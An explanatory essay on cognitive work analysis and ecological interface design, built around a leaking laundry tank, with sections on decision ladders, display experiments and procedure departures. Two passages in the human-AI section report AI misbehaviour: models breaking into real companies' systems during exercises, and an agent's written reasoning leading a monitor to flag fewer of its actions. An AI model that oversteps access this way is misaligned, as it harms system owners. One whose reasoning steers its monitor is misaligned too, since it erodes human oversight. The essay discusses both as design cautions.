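The work domain is whatever people act on and the surroundings that limit what they can do. An analyst describes it without mentioning any particular event or task, usually with an abstraction hierarchy, which describes the same system at several levels, from its purposes down to its physical parts. Vicente and Rasmussen use five levels for process plants, and other kinds of work may need a different number.

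| Level | What it describes | The laundry's tank |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Supply 8 litres a second at 30 °C, without overflowing |
| Abstract function | Flows that must balance | Water in, out and stored; heat in, out and stored |
| Generalised function | Basic functions | Pumping, storing, heating, delivering |
| Physical function | Components, their capacities and connections | Pumps A and B (up to 6 litres a second each), tank, heater, outlet valve |
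| Physical form | Appearance and location | Pump A by the door, pump B behind the tank |

Going up a level explains why something is there, and going down explains how the system achieves it. Pump A is there to bring in water. If it stops, the operator can go up to "pumping" and back down to pump B, which does the same job. A parts list sorted by size or supplier would not show this connection.

The links also shorten the search for a cause. If the water reaching the laundry is too cold, the operator can start from the heat balance and look only at what affects it, such as the heater and the cold water coming in. The operator can leave the outlet valve for later, because letting water out of a well-mixed tank does not change the temperature of the remaining water.

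In *Cognitive Work Analysis*, Naikar (2011) traces the levels to Rasmussen's study of technicians repairing electronic instruments and to later work in a power station. As people shifted from thinking about purposes to thinking about parts, they also tended to look at smaller pieces of the equipment. One technician began with a computer that could not communicate with its tape or disk and narrowed the search to a transistor that looked burnt.

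Vicente and Rasmussen cite studies of chess players, programmers and nuclear operators whose reasoning also fits the hierarchy. This fit is modest evidence, since a flexible scheme can fit many kinds of reasoning. Stronger evidence is that people in nearly all of these studies started at a high level and worked down, as the theory predicts.

### How a fault breaks a constraint

The main argument for using this method for unforeseen events concerns faults. While a system works as intended, certain relations hold between its variables, which Vicente and Rasmussen call constraints. A fault changes how the system works and so breaks at least one constraint, whether or not anyone foresaw the fault, which means that detecting a fault is a matter of detecting a broken constraint.

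Suppose the laundry's tank contains 6,000 litres. The meters show 10 litres a second coming in and 8 going out, so the tank should gain 2 litres a second, or 120 litres in a minute. The level gauge shows a gain of only 30 litres in that minute, or half a litre a second. That leaves 1.5 litres a second unaccounted for.

The operator now knows that something is wrong and how large the discrepancy is, without having suspected any particular fault. No single reading looks odd, and the level is even rising. In Bainbridge's example, a controller hides a leak by adding more water. The same subtraction would expose that leak while the level still looked normal.

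The calculation holds only if the tank is watertight, the meters cover every flow and the instruments are right, and one of these conditions has failed. The tank may be leaking, the inflow meter may read too high, the outflow meter may read too low, or the level gauge may show only a quarter of the real gain.

A heat balance helps to choose between these explanations. Warming a litre of water by one degree takes 4.2 kilojoules. If cold water arrives at 10 °C and the tank is at 30 °C, warming 10 litres a second takes 10 × 20 × 4.2 = 840 kilowatts. If the heater is running at that power and 10 litres a second really are coming in, the tank stays at 30 °C, even if it leaks, because the leaking water is at the same temperature as the rest.

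If only 8.5 litres a second are coming in, they absorb 714 kilowatts. The other 126 kilowatts warm the tank by about 0.3 degrees in the first minute. A rising temperature therefore suggests that either the inflow meter is wrong or water is escaping from the pipe between the meter and the tank. With a thermostat, the temperature would stay constant and the heater's power would fall, so the operator would need to see the power as well.

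If the temperature is steady, a short test narrows the possible causes further. The operator switches off the heater and both pumps, closes the outlet and watches the gauge.

| Explanation | Temperature with the heater at 840 kW | Level with everything off |
|---|---|---|
| The tank leaks | Steady | Falls by 90 litres a minute |
| Less water arrives than the meter shows | Rises | Steady |
| The outflow meter reads too low | Steady | Steady |
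| The level gauge understates changes | Steady | Steady |

A dipstick reading would distinguish between the last two. The table assumes that there is only one fault and that the temperature and power readings are accurate, but both assumptions may be false in a real plant.

This procedure works only if the operator can see every variable in the balance. Without an outflow meter, a rise of 30 litres a minute could mean that the laundry is using more water. Because nobody knows in advance which constraint will break, Vicente and Rasmussen conclude that an interface must show every constraint that matters to the system's goals. Ecological interfaces address the separate problem of how to draw them.

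Sensor noise limits how small a leak the balance can detect. If each flow meter may be wrong by 2 percent, the two together can be off by 0.36 litres a second. A loss of 1.5 litres a second stands out, but a leak of 0.3 litres a second could go unnoticed. Naikar lists missing, noisy and failed sensors among the unsolved problems for displays based on this method.

Automatic fault detection relies on the same idea. Control engineers compare a plant's readings with a mathematical model of normal operation and examine the difference, called the residual. Here the residual is 1.5 litres a second. Vicente and Rasmussen also describe a program by Davis that diagnosed faults in electronic circuits by comparing actual values with those a healthy circuit should produce, so it needed no list of known faults. Their own approach instead leaves detection, diagnosis and remedy to the operator.

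### Control tasks and the decision ladder

The second analysis covers what needs to be done in recurring situations, such as filling the tank in the morning or losing a pump, without specifying who does it. Because analysts must know the situation's goals in advance, this analysis is less useful than the first when something entirely new happens.

Its tool is the decision ladder, a diagram of the steps a decision might involve. The steps rise on one side from noticing a problem to judging the options, then descend on the other side to carrying out a plan. Each activity produces a state of knowledge that can be used in the next. Suppose pump A stops while both pumps are delivering 5 litres a second.

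| Activity | What the operator then knows |
|---|---|
| Notice the alarm | Something needs attention |
| Gather readings | Inflow has dropped from 10 to 5 litres a second |
| Identify the state | Pump A has stopped |
| Predict the consequences | Even with pump B at its maximum of 6, the tank will lose 2 litres a second |
| Weigh the options against the goals | It is better to wash slowly than to stop |
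| Define the task | Match the outflow and the heating to an inflow of 6 |
| Plan the steps | Turn up pump B, turn down the heater, partly close the valve |

The operator then carries out the steps. The prediction shows how much time there is. If it takes 1,200 litres to cover the heater, 4,800 of the 6,000 litres can drain before it is exposed, which takes 40 minutes. The heat balance also shows that six litres a second need only 504 kilowatts, which an operator could easily miss. If the heater stayed at 840 kilowatts, the water would head towards 43 °C.

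Experienced people seldom go through every stage of the ladder. *Revisualizing the Decision Ladder in Terms of Flow* (2026) explains that Rasmussen drew it after seeing expert troubleshooters skip stages. The ladder shows two kinds of shortcut. A leap goes directly from one state of knowledge to another. For instance, someone who understands the system's state may already know from experience which task to perform (*Using the Decision Ladder to Understand Human Decision-Making Processes*). A shunt starts from an activity. For example, while still gathering readings, the laundry's operator might notice that pump A's usual rattle has stopped and know at once what to do.

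Shortcuts save time, but in an unfamiliar event they can lead to the wrong action. An operator who has often seen a worn pump fill the tank slowly may go straight from "the tank is filling slowly" to "turn up the pumps". If the tank is leaking, this sends more water out through the leak. A designer can see from the ladder that this shortcut skips the water balance, so the balance should be visible next to the pump controls.

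Analysts can build a ladder from interviews to guide the design of a decision aid. *Leaps and shunts* did this for an engine oil leak, using interviews with six airline pilots. Building a ladder is harder when nobody has done the job yet. Elix and Naikar (2008) developed a method for future systems, in which the ladder's entries are questions a decision-maker would need to answer. For the tank, these might include "How long will the water last?" and "Can the laundry use less?"

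### Strategies, people and competencies

The third analysis covers the different ways of doing each task. To find the missing 1.5 litres a second, the operator could recognise the figures from last time, when someone had left the drain open. Or the operator could suppose that the tank leaks, work out what the gauge should read with everything switched off, and compare that with the actual reading.

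Naikar reports that the technicians in Rasmussen's study did not favour testing a suspected fault in this way because it took so much time and effort. A purely descriptive study might therefore leave this strategy out, but a formative analysis includes it because better tools could make it easier. A computer could calculate how each suspected fault would affect the level and temperature, and the operator would only have to compare the results with the actual readings. People also change strategy partway through a task, so a good design lets them switch without starting again.

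The fourth analysis, social organisation, concerns who could do the work. Suppose the laundry has an operator in a control room, a mechanic on the floor and an automatic controller. The controller can check the balances every second. The operator can ring the laundry and ask it to use less water. The mechanic can see a puddle. None of them can easily do all three, so finding a leak may take all of them.

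Rasmussen and Vicente give six criteria for dividing up work:

- what each person or machine is competent to do
- who has the information or the means to act
- how much coordination the arrangement needs
- how evenly it shares the workload
- whether it is safe and reliable
- whether it complies with regulations

If only a qualified electrician may open the heater's casing, for instance, that rules out the operator however quiet the shift is.

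Naikar and Elix criticise the original version of this step for describing arrangements that people already use in familiar situations, such as how a surgeon and an anaesthetist divide their work. They add a way to map who could take on which work in any situation.

The fifth analysis compares the combined demands with what people can do, using Rasmussen's three levels of control. At the skill level, the laundry's operator needs to adjust the outlet valve smoothly. At the rule level, they need to know that both pumps must stop when the tank is nearly full. At the knowledge level, they need to understand the two balances well enough to reason about a leak they have never seen. The result guides both training and the design of the equipment. Brunswik's experiment showed that people occasionally make large mistakes in arithmetic, so it would be sensible to have the panel do the subtraction.

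### A crew for an aircraft that did not exist

Naikar and colleagues used cognitive work analysis to design a team for an Airborne Early Warning and Control aircraft, which carries a radar and a crew who direct other aircraft. Australia intended to buy the aircraft, but it had not been built yet, so analysts could not watch a crew at work on it. They also could not list all the crew's tasks, because much of the technology was still undecided. They could still analyse the aircraft's purposes, the functions it needed and the limits on its crew.

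The resulting design let the crew change its size, the number of levels in its hierarchy and who did what. On some missions, for example, a deputy would take over administrative work from the mission commander. On others, the same person could do a different job or relieve colleagues so they could rest.

The Royal Australian Air Force adopted the design, which experts had judged better than the others they considered. The analysis also led the Defence Department to change the aircraft's technical specifications to suit the crew. The changes cost the government nothing because it had not yet signed a contract with the manufacturer.

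This shows that the method can influence an expensive project at a useful moment, but not that the crew performed better. Naikar says nobody tested the design against an alternative, since there was no aircraft, prototype or simulator to test it on. Even a later success would be hard to interpret, because good displays might have made any team look good. The Defence Department took separate precautions in case the design proved unsuitable. Naikar reviews four such defence projects, and none included an experimental test. Nearly all the controlled experiments are about displays.

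### Objections

The most practical objection to cognitive work analysis is the labour it takes. Naikar accepts that the method is hard to learn and to do well. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, point out that small projects may lack the time and expertise for any formal analysis. They tried simple criteria, such as how much a task varies and how high the stakes are, for deciding whether AI should do a task alone, support a person or work back and forth with one. They applied the criteria to three scientific jobs, including genome annotation.

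A checklist like this takes less effort, but its criteria deal mainly with the task as people do it now, so it shares the weakness of descriptive methods when something new happens. Another way to save effort is to do only part of the analysis. Most published work concentrates on the work domain, which is also the part that matters most for unforeseen events. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* also suggests working in less detail. In an earlier project on military aircraft, the final design seemed to depend more on a broad understanding of the work than on the details the team had collected, though the paper notes that the team may have gained that understanding by collecting the details.

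Sceptics also doubt that two analysts would produce the same model. *Validating Methods in Cognitive Engineering* compared models of two similar naval combat vessels and found them alike in scope and content. Burns, Bisantz and Roth (2004), in *Lessons from a comparison of work domain models*, likewise found similarities between independently developed models of two command-and-control settings. These results are encouraging, but a fair test would have two teams model the same system. Neither comparison did this, so any differences between the models could have come from the systems or from the analysts.

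Readers of Vicente's definition of a work domain have disputed whether the model may include automation. For the laundry, this determines whether the thermostat belongs in the hierarchy. An analyst who leaves it out may miss that it can hide a change in the inflow. *Work Domain Analysis*, by Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan, discusses differences between Rasmussen's approach and Vicente's, and illustrates the authors' own method with a home so that readers can check the model against something they know well.

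Some constraints are social rather than physical. No equation like the tank's water balance determines what should happen in a hospital or an army. Naikar argues that laws, values and customs also limit what people can acceptably do, and widens the definition of a work domain to include them. Rasmussen and colleagues modelled a hospital this way, with separate domains for a patient's private life and health and for the hospital's cure, care and administration. The model includes public opinion and legal and economic limits as well as beds and equipment, and shows where the concerns of doctors, nurses and managers overlap.

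The reply shows that analysts can describe social constraints, but the argument about faults is still weaker for these constraints. Adding up the readings reveals when water is missing from the tank, whereas a tired nurse skipping a conversation that a patient needed may not produce any inconsistent reading. People can also disagree about what a social constraint requires, or change it.

The hardest objection to answer is that analysts also overlook things. Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledge that the choice of levels depends on the observer's knowledge and interests. If small amounts of detergent seep back into the laundry's tank, both balances still hold, and the operator could notice only if the analyst had thought to include the purity of the water. The boiler that used the weather in Birmingham, Alabama, broke the constraint that the outdoor reading should match the temperature outside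 the house. A designer who took the reading for granted would not have displayed its source.

So the method still requires foresight, but designers have to foresee relations instead of events, which is usually easier because one relation covers many events. For example, a cracked tank, an open drain, a faulty meter and a neighbour's hose would all show up in the water balance. However, nobody can prove that a list of constraints is complete, and people may not notice or understand a broken constraint even when it is displayed.

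### Systems of several people and AI tools

*Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* argues that many models of automation do not suit emergencies or military operations. These models describe one person supervising one machine and rank how much the machine does, but in such settings many people and machines depend on one another and their abilities change with the situation. The paper cites a study of military transport planning in which computer-generated options were usually out of date because circumstances or the commander's priorities had changed. When planners could adjust the computer's assumptions and add their own options, they considered a wider range than they might have found alone.

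Its proposal keeps the five analyses but treats both people and machines as actors. The first three do not specify which actor does the work. The fourth examines which people or machines could do it, and the fifth, now called actor competencies, covers what both people and machines need.

The paper's example is an imaginary ambulance service. Software finds a driver the fastest route, but a dispatcher overhears a colleague mention a blocked road and suggests a detour. The driver reaches the blockage, sees a way around it across a golf course and takes it, and the software recalculates the rest of the journey. No one planned this division of work, which was possible because the dispatcher, driver and software could each change the route and respond to the others' changes. A design that gave route planning entirely to the software would have left the ambulance waiting at the blockage.

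When AI systems improve quickly, analysts using this approach could keep most of the first three analyses and revise the last two. A new AI model changes who could do the work and what help they need, but not the purpose of an ambulance service or the roads it uses.

AI agents also complicate the method's idea of a constraint, which covers both what is impossible and what is unacceptable. Equipment enforces the first kind, but the second works only if the actor respects it. Suppose an agent must keep the laundry supplied with water, and the building's control system also lets it open a valve to the fire sprinklers' supply. Opening the valve would restore the balance in the tank. A human operator would probably see why the sprinklers' water is off limits, but Anthropic's incidents, in which models broke into real companies' systems during exercises, suggest that an agent might not. Designers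 would need to make the most important unacceptable actions impossible for such an agent, in this case by locking the valve or denying the agent access to it.

*Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated this use of the method, and that more work is needed on how to represent the properties of "intelligent" machines. The analysis also takes more effort because it has to cover a whole organisation. The paper's optimism is based on earlier successes with displays and human teams, which are reasonable grounds for trying the method but not evidence that it works for AI.

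## Displays designed for faults nobody foresaw

The laundry's operator could detect a leak by comparing three readings, but had to know which three and get the arithmetic right. Ecological interface design, which Vicente and Rasmussen proposed around 1990, draws such relations on a screen so that people can see when one no longer holds without calculating anything. According to *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* (van Paassen, Borst and colleagues, 2018), the word "ecological" refers to the work of the psychologist James Gibson, who studied how surroundings guide action. A tired walker can see that a log would do as a seat without measuring its height, and an ecological display should make the state of a power plant as easy to see.

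### What a list of events leaves out

After Three Mile Island, designers commonly chose a set of events, worked out what an operator would need to know to diagnose each one, and put that information in the control room. Suppose the laundry's designers list three events: a pump stops, the heater burns out, and the tank overflows. They install a light for each pump, a power gauge for the heater and a level gauge. They leave out an outflow meter because the operator doesn't need one to diagnose any of these events. Without it, the operator cannot do the subtraction that would reveal a leak.

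Vicente and Rasmussen conclude that this procedure cannot, by definition, cope with unanticipated events. An unlisted fault may happen to show up on instruments that designers chose for other reasons, as a large leak would on the level gauge. But nobody has checked that it will, and a longer list would still omit any event that nobody thought of.

An incomplete display can also discourage people from thinking about what is missing. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people diagrams of possible faults with some categories removed, and people tended to ignore the missing categories. Technical experts did too, and telling people to consider unlisted faults only partly helped. In a later study of management decisions, people with a deliberately incomplete diagram did worse than people with no diagram.

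Displaying every sensor reading is not enough either. In *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, Vicente and Rasmussen (1990) imagine tying a pair of shoes by typing commands to two robot arms while watching 15 dials, which give three coordinates each for both arms, both laces and the shoe. The dials show every position, but someone watching them would find it very hard to tell that a lace had snapped.

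### One principle for each level of control

Ecological interface design has three principles, which correspond to skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behavior. In general, it aims for a display that never makes people think harder than the task requires but helps them when they do have to think.

At the skill level, operators should act directly on what they see, such as by dragging a valve's marker with a mouse instead of typing a command. The display should also combine small elements into larger patterns, just as people combine small movements into longer ones. A practised musician, for example, reads a group of notes as one shape and plays it as one movement.

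At the rule level, each cue on the display should correspond consistently to one constraint in the process. At Three Mile Island, the pressuriser level was a reliable cue in normal operation but misled the operators in the accident. Vicente and Rasmussen call this a procedural trap, and argue that the display should have shown directly that the water had reached boiling conditions. The engineer Leo Beltracchi applied this principle in a display for nuclear plants, based on a standard diagram of how water and steam carry heat through a power plant. One plant installed the display, and the operators there liked it.

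For the knowledge level, the display should show the whole abstraction hierarchy, from the system's purposes down to its parts. Operators can then trace a problem from one level to the next without keeping all the connections in their heads.

The approach does not dictate what the screen looks like. *What does an 'Ecological Interface' look like?* (2018), by one of the approach's developers, says the question in its title is impossible to answer because the approach is a process for finding useful representations, not a visual style.

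### Drawing a balance

Vicente and Rasmussen worked out their example on DURESS, a simulated water system with two tanks. Two pumped streams can each supply either tank. The operator uses six valves, two pumps and two heaters to keep one tank at 40 °C and the other at 20 °C while meeting the demand for water from both.

The volume of water in a tank, *V*, should change at the rate

d*V*/d*t* = (*W*<sub>in</sub> − *W*<sub>out</sub>) / ρ

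where *W*<sub>in</sub> and *W*<sub>out</sub> are the masses of water flowing in and out each second and ρ is the density of water. The display turns this equation into a four-sided figure. The length of the top edge shows the inflow and the length of the bottom edge shows the outflow. One side is upright, and the other joins the ends of the two edges. The height stands for the density, which does not change, so the lean of the joining side shows how fast the volume should be changing. Operators can read the figure as a funnel. If the top is wider, the tank should be filling, and if the bottom is wider, it should be emptying. A scale at the side shows the actual volume.

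A fault appears as a mismatch between the funnel's shape and the movement of the water level. A leaning side alone does not indicate a fault, because the side also leans when somebody is filling the tank on purpose. In Bainbridge's example, a controller hides a growing leak by letting in more water. Eight minutes after the leak starts, 58 litres a minute are coming in and 50 are going to the plant. The funnel is wider at the top, as if the tank were filling, but the level is not moving.

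The disagreement is harder to see when the level moves too slowly. The laundry's tank should have gained 120 litres in a minute but gained only 30. On a 10,000-litre scale half a metre tall, that is a rise of 1.5 millimetres instead of 6. A designer could add a second line to the funnel, drawn from the measured change in level. The two lines would separate only when the balance failed.

A second funnel shows the heat entering and leaving the tank, with different shading for heat from the heater and heat in the incoming water. Between the two funnels, a diagonal line converts stored heat into temperature. Its steepness depends on the volume, because the same heat in more water means a lower temperature. If somebody increases the volume of a tank at 30 °C by half with water at 0 °C, the line's slope changes and the temperature falls to 20 °C.

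Operators can learn from this picture that it is best to settle the volume first, because changing the volume disturbs the temperature but adjusting the heater does not disturb the volume. When Moray and colleagues studied a similar system, most people had worked this out after 12 attempts at running it. Vicente and Rasmussen expected people to learn it sooner from a display where they could watch the diagonal turn.

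The picture also narrows the search for a fault. If the temperature drifts and the diagonal has turned, the operator should look at the water balance. If it has not turned, the fault is in the heat balance, and the shading shows whether the heater or the incoming water is responsible. A blocked valve is even easier to find, because the display shows an open setting with no flow beside it.

### Experiments with the water system

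The first experiment compared this display with a more basic one, which showed only the settings of the valves, pumps and heaters and the values the operator had to control. Novices and people with theoretical expertise watched the system run for 25 to 30 seconds, then recalled the final readings and said whether anything was wrong. Some runs were normal, some contained one fault, and some had readings that broke the laws of physics.

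To see how people would handle unfamiliar events, the researchers gave participants no feedback, no training in diagnosis and no hint about which faults to expect. The ecological display led to better diagnoses, mainly among the experts. Participants who diagnosed accurately also tended to remember the flows and balances well, but memory for the component settings was not significantly related to diagnostic accuracy.

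People remembered less from the impossible runs, although the ecological display looked much the same. Vicente and Rasmussen infer that its advantage in the memory task did not come from attractive graphics alone. But the basic display left out the flow readings, so the experiment could not separate the effect of the extra information from the effect of how it was drawn. A plain table of the same flows might have helped the experts nearly as much. The distinction matters because Vicente and Rasmussen hold that analysis can settle what a display should contain, but that experiments are needed to find the best form.

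Watching for half a minute is also very different from running a plant. Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente later had people operate a version of DURESS regularly for six months, using one of the two displays. Individuals differed a great deal. People who thought about what the ecological display showed came to understand the system in terms of its functions and performed well. Those who only learned which action went with which pattern gained shallow knowledge and performed poorly, though no worse than people with the basic display. The second principle carries this risk because a cue that lets people act correctly without thinking also lets them avoid learning why the action works.

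### Six crews at a boiling-water reactor

The Halden laboratory, with two Canadian universities, tested ecological displays on professional operators. Six crews from a boiling-water reactor, in which the reactor's own steam drives the turbine, worked in a full simulator of an identical 1,200-megawatt plant. Each crew had a reactor operator and a turbine operator, but the new displays covered only the turbine side, so the results concern the turbine operators.

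Lau and colleagues compared three displays. The traditional one reproduced the plant's wall panels on a screen. The advanced one kept the same diagrams but added graphics and small trend charts, which process experts had chosen. The third was ecological. Each crew worked through six scenarios, two with each display. The plant's procedures could resolve the disturbances in three scenarios but not in the other three.

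The first alarm came five to ten minutes into every scenario, but an attentive operator could notice before then that something was wrong. After the alarm, the crew had 30 to 40 minutes to deal with the disturbance. A process expert awarded points for actions that experts had listed in advance, and the operators rated how difficult the work had been.

| Scenario | Before the first alarm | After the first alarm |
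|---|---|---|
| Procedures covered it | Little difference between displays | Little difference between displays |
| Procedures did not cover it | Ecological display clearly better | Little difference between displays |

The advantage thus appeared when operators had neither an alarm nor a procedure to rely on. It did not last into the second phase, although the theory implied it should. Lau and colleagues suggest that by then operators were partly carrying out plans they had already made, which requires less problem-solving. The designers had also kept the traditional way of operating the controls, so the trial did not really test the first principle.

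The researchers also measured situation awareness, meaning how well operators understood the state of the plant and where it was heading. *Supporting Situation Awareness through Ecological Interface Design* (Burns, Jamieson and colleagues, 2007) reports that the ecological displays again had an advantage over traditional ones only in scenarios beyond the plant's design basis, where no procedure applied. This agreement is encouraging, but both results come from the same experiment, so one does not independently confirm the other.

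Six crews is a small sample for such a detailed comparison. The trial had 12 combinations of display, scenario type and phase, with one score from each crew in each combination. The main finding therefore depends on six scores for each display, and one or two unusual runs could have changed it. Chance would produce the overall pattern about one time in fifty. The trial also tested a simpler prediction, that the ecological displays would help more whenever procedures did not cover the situation, but this effect was not statistically significant when the two phases were combined.

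Lau and colleagues adjusted the scores for the operators' ratings of difficulty. The adjusted scores show how well operators performed at a given workload, so they leave out any benefit from reducing the workload. Both newer displays seem to have made the work easier than the traditional one did.

Other features of the trial probably made the ecological displays less effective. The crews had about seven hours of training, whereas the traditional screens copied panels they already knew. Crews using the ecological displays also had to switch to traditional screens for the rest of the plant. The trial gives good reason to think that such displays can help operators notice unfamiliar trouble early. It was too small to show how much they help, and it did not measure whether plants with these displays have fewer accidents.

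### Complexity, training and sensors

Some of the difficulties emerged only as designers gained experience. In *Beyond Ecological Interface Design*, Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek (2014) describe several usability concerns and misconceptions that arose from their own and others' work. They expect the label "ecological" to become redundant as more engineers design displays that support "productive thinking".

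One complaint about ecological displays is that they look complicated, and a screen with two funnels, a diagonal and a row of valves is busier than a temperature reading. But by Ashby's law, somebody has to handle the complexity of the process, and a simple display may leave more of it for the operator to work out. This justifies only the complexity that comes from the process. A badly drawn funnel adds unnecessary difficulty, which user tests can reveal.

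People need training to use such a display, though some assume otherwise. Vicente and Rasmussen designed theirs for experienced operators who had been through rigorous training and used the same display every day. They expected operators to learn much about the system by using the display, but still wanted separate instruction for faults, since an operator has usually never seen the particular fault before. The DURESS results support this, because the people who already knew the theory gained most from the display.

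The dependence on sensors is more troublesome. Sensor noise causes a slight mismatch between the funnel and the level even when nothing is wrong, and operators have to learn how much mismatch is normal. A meter that fails outright produces a convincing but false picture, though the balance may at least show that the readings are inconsistent, which a row of separate dials would not.

Sometimes no sensor can measure a quantity that the display needs. Vicente and Rasmussen suggest that designers can sometimes calculate it from other readings, but a balance can expose a fault only if sensors measure each of its terms independently. Suppose the laundry has no outflow meter, and the display calculates the outflow from the other two readings. If 10 litres a second are coming in and the level shows a gain of half a litre a second, the display will draw an outflow of 9.5 litres a second. The funnel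 will then agree with the level, and the leak will look like extra demand for water.

### Showing limits to pilots

Designers have since applied the approach to aircraft, where it serves a somewhat different purpose. Pilots rarely need to find out exactly what has broken. They reconfigure the aircraft if necessary, watch their resources and find somewhere to land, leaving the diagnosis to mechanics. Van Paassen and colleagues describe this strategy and cite Qantas flight 32 as a success for it.

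Displays for pilots concentrate on what the aircraft can still do. One design shows a picture of the terrain ahead and draws on it the steepest climb the aircraft can sustain, so the pilot can see whether the aircraft will clear a ridge. It also shows how much time is left to begin pulling up. This should help with an unexpected ridge, but an unexpected fault may change how steeply the aircraft can climb. If the software calculates the climb from an undamaged aircraft's performance, the display will show a climb too steep for a damaged one.

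Most of these designs cover only one span of time, such as the next few seconds of a manoeuvre or the hours of a whole flight. When van Paassen and colleagues reviewed the work, nobody had yet combined the designs into one display. Pilots' training and instruments are highly standardised, so new displays have to supplement the existing ones at first.

A visible limit can tempt people to go right up to it. If the laundry's display marks 1,200 litres as the level at which the heater is exposed, an operator in a hurry may let the tank drain to 1,250. *Risk perception in ecological information systems* attributes this problem to what designers choose to show. Most ecological displays have shown physical limits but not the rules and procedures that keep people at a distance from them.

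The same work tested a remedy with 16 professional pilots, who had to avoid terrain using an ecological display. When the display also showed a rule-based limit, the pilots kept further from the ground, understood the task better, and made better trade-offs between safety and performance. For the laundry, this would mean drawing a second line at, say, 2,000 litres. In an emergency, an operator who can see both lines knows how much margin the rule provides and what will happen if they use it. The result does not show whether pilots would still respect the rule after years of crossing it without harm, the kind of drift Rasmussen described in organisations.

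### Displays that explain the automation

The funnel shows the state of the water, but not what an automatic controller will do about it. Automation transparency means showing people what an automated system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Zhang and colleagues describe a fuller version for autonomous ships, in which the software presents its decision, its reasoning and the alternatives. It might show that the ship is about to turn to starboard, which collision rule requires the turn, and how close the other vessel will come. They also report evidence that people make worse decisions under greater strain when their picture of the situation differs from the machine's.

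Transparency helps with problems that an ecological display can miss. When adaptive cruise control speeds up on a slip road, the car violates no physical constraint, so a drawing of its forces would look normal. A message saying "resuming 70 mph" would warn the driver in time. An ecological display can show the leak in the tank, which transparency can miss. The controller's message "opening valve to hold level" accurately describes its action but doesn't reveal the leak, because the controller has no representation of leaks.

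Explanations can help people catch certain errors. In a 2016 experiment by Joseph Mercado and colleagues, participants directed unmanned vehicles with help from software that recommended plans. In three of every eight missions, the software's first choice was wrong because it did not account for outside information, such as the commander's intentions. Participants performed better when the software gave more explanation, and their workload and response times did not increase. But they had the information that exposed the errors, and someone facing an unforeseen event may not know what the software has failed to account for.

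An explanation can also make a wrong decision more persuasive. The flight-planning software that Layton and colleagues tested treated forecasts as certain. If it had explained its route between the two thunderstorms, it could accurately have shown that the route avoided both storms as forecast, which might have reassured the pilots further.

Mythos 5's written reasoning had a similar effect on Anthropic's monitoring program, which flagged far more of the agent's actions when it could not read that reasoning. People may be harder or easier to persuade than a language model, so the result may not apply directly to a control room. But it suggests that a display should let people check an explanation against readings that do not depend on it.

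For the leaking tank, the controller's message could appear beside the funnel. Eight minutes after the leak begins, the operator would see that the controller is opening the valve to hold the level, that the tank should be filling but is not, and that the valve is supplying 58 of a possible 100 litres a minute. The leak grows by one litre a minute every minute, so the operator would have 42 minutes to find it before the level began to fall.

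## Authority, teamwork and training for surprises

A good display can show an operator that a tank is leaking, but it doesn't determine what the operator is allowed to do about it. Suppose the laundry's written procedure is to keep both pumps running until the washing is finished, but the quickest way to confirm a leak is to stop them. The manager will criticise the operator for not using judgement if the pumps keep running and the tank empties, or for not following the procedure if stopping them spoils a load of washing and there is no leak.

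### Two ways to be wrong

Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, calls this a double bind. His example is Swissair flight 111, whose crew had too little time to finish their checklist for a fire on board. The co-pilot wanted to descend quickly and dump fuel early to make the aircraft light enough to land. The captain told him not to descend too fast, kept to the smoke checklists and put off the decision about fuel. All 229 people on board died. The co-pilot's plan looks better in hindsight, but neither pilot knew how bad the fire was. Canadian investigators concluded that even an immediate diversion would probably have come too late.

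After an accident like this, managers can demand stricter compliance or allow more freedom. Dekker argues that pressure to comply makes people wait for more evidence before they depart from a procedure, and they may not have time to wait. Giving people more freedom without the skill to use it leads to more departures that go wrong. Suppose three crews each face 100 situations in which a procedure looks doubtful, and the procedure is unsuitable in 20 of them.

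| Crew | Wrongly keeps to the procedure | Wrongly departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 of 20 | 4 of 80 |
| Bold | 2 of 20 | 24 of 80 |
| Skilled | 2 of 20 | 4 of 80 |

The cautious crew makes 14 mistakes and the bold crew makes 26. But if wrongly keeping to the procedure does ten times as much harm as wrongly departing from it, the cautious crew does more than twice as much harm as the bold one (104 units against 44). A manager who orders more caution or more boldness reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, and which order is better depends on how much harm each kind does. Crews need better judgement to reduce both kinds, as in the bottom row.

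Dekker therefore wants organisations to train people in when and how to adapt, though he admits that the way to train them "remains elusive". In one of his few examples, from an airline, overloaded pilots drop some tasks anyway, so the airline can decide beforehand which tasks they should drop first and have them practise dropping those.

### Permission, signs and telling others

Managers often don't know how far practice has moved from the written procedure. In aircraft maintenance, Dekker writes, supervisors take a mechanic's signature to mean that he followed the procedure, while mechanics take it to mean that they got the job done despite missing parts or a half-hour deadline. Mechanics pass on their methods in unofficial notes. Some of these methods are improvements, but each shortcut that ends well can become normal practice, and the next shortcut then departs from that practice instead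 of from the written procedure.

Counting violations after accidents does not show which departures from procedure are dangerous. A study for an aircraft manufacturer listed pilots' deviation from basic procedure as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents. Dekker objects that safe flights may contain just as many deviations. Without a count of those, the figure can't show how much deviating adds to the risk, or that deviating is safe.

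An organisation can still decide in advance who may depart from a plan. Naikar and Elix review a field study by Bigley and Roberts of a fire department that accepted improvisation if it served the department's goals and was unlikely to hurt anyone. One of the department's rules forbade teams to attack a fire from opposite sides, because one team's hoses can push the fire towards the other team. A firefighter nevertheless described an incident in which this was the main tactic, which could only be safe if both teams knew about it.

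People also need to know which signs justify departing from a procedure. The cases so far suggest a few: the procedure assumes a condition that does not hold, a step has not had its expected effect, or the next step would defeat the procedure's purpose. Writing "use judgement" in a caution is not enough, since the nuclear crews still waited for an explicit criterion.

The 1949 forest fire at Mann Gulch, Montana, shows what happens when others don't understand a departure from procedure. Dekker mentions it because firefighters died still carrying the heavy tools they had orders to keep, even though their foreman had told them to drop them. The foreman then burned a patch of grass, lay down in the ashes and survived as the main fire passed around it. The crew didn't join him because they had never seen this done and he had no time to explain it.

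### Stating the purpose of a plan

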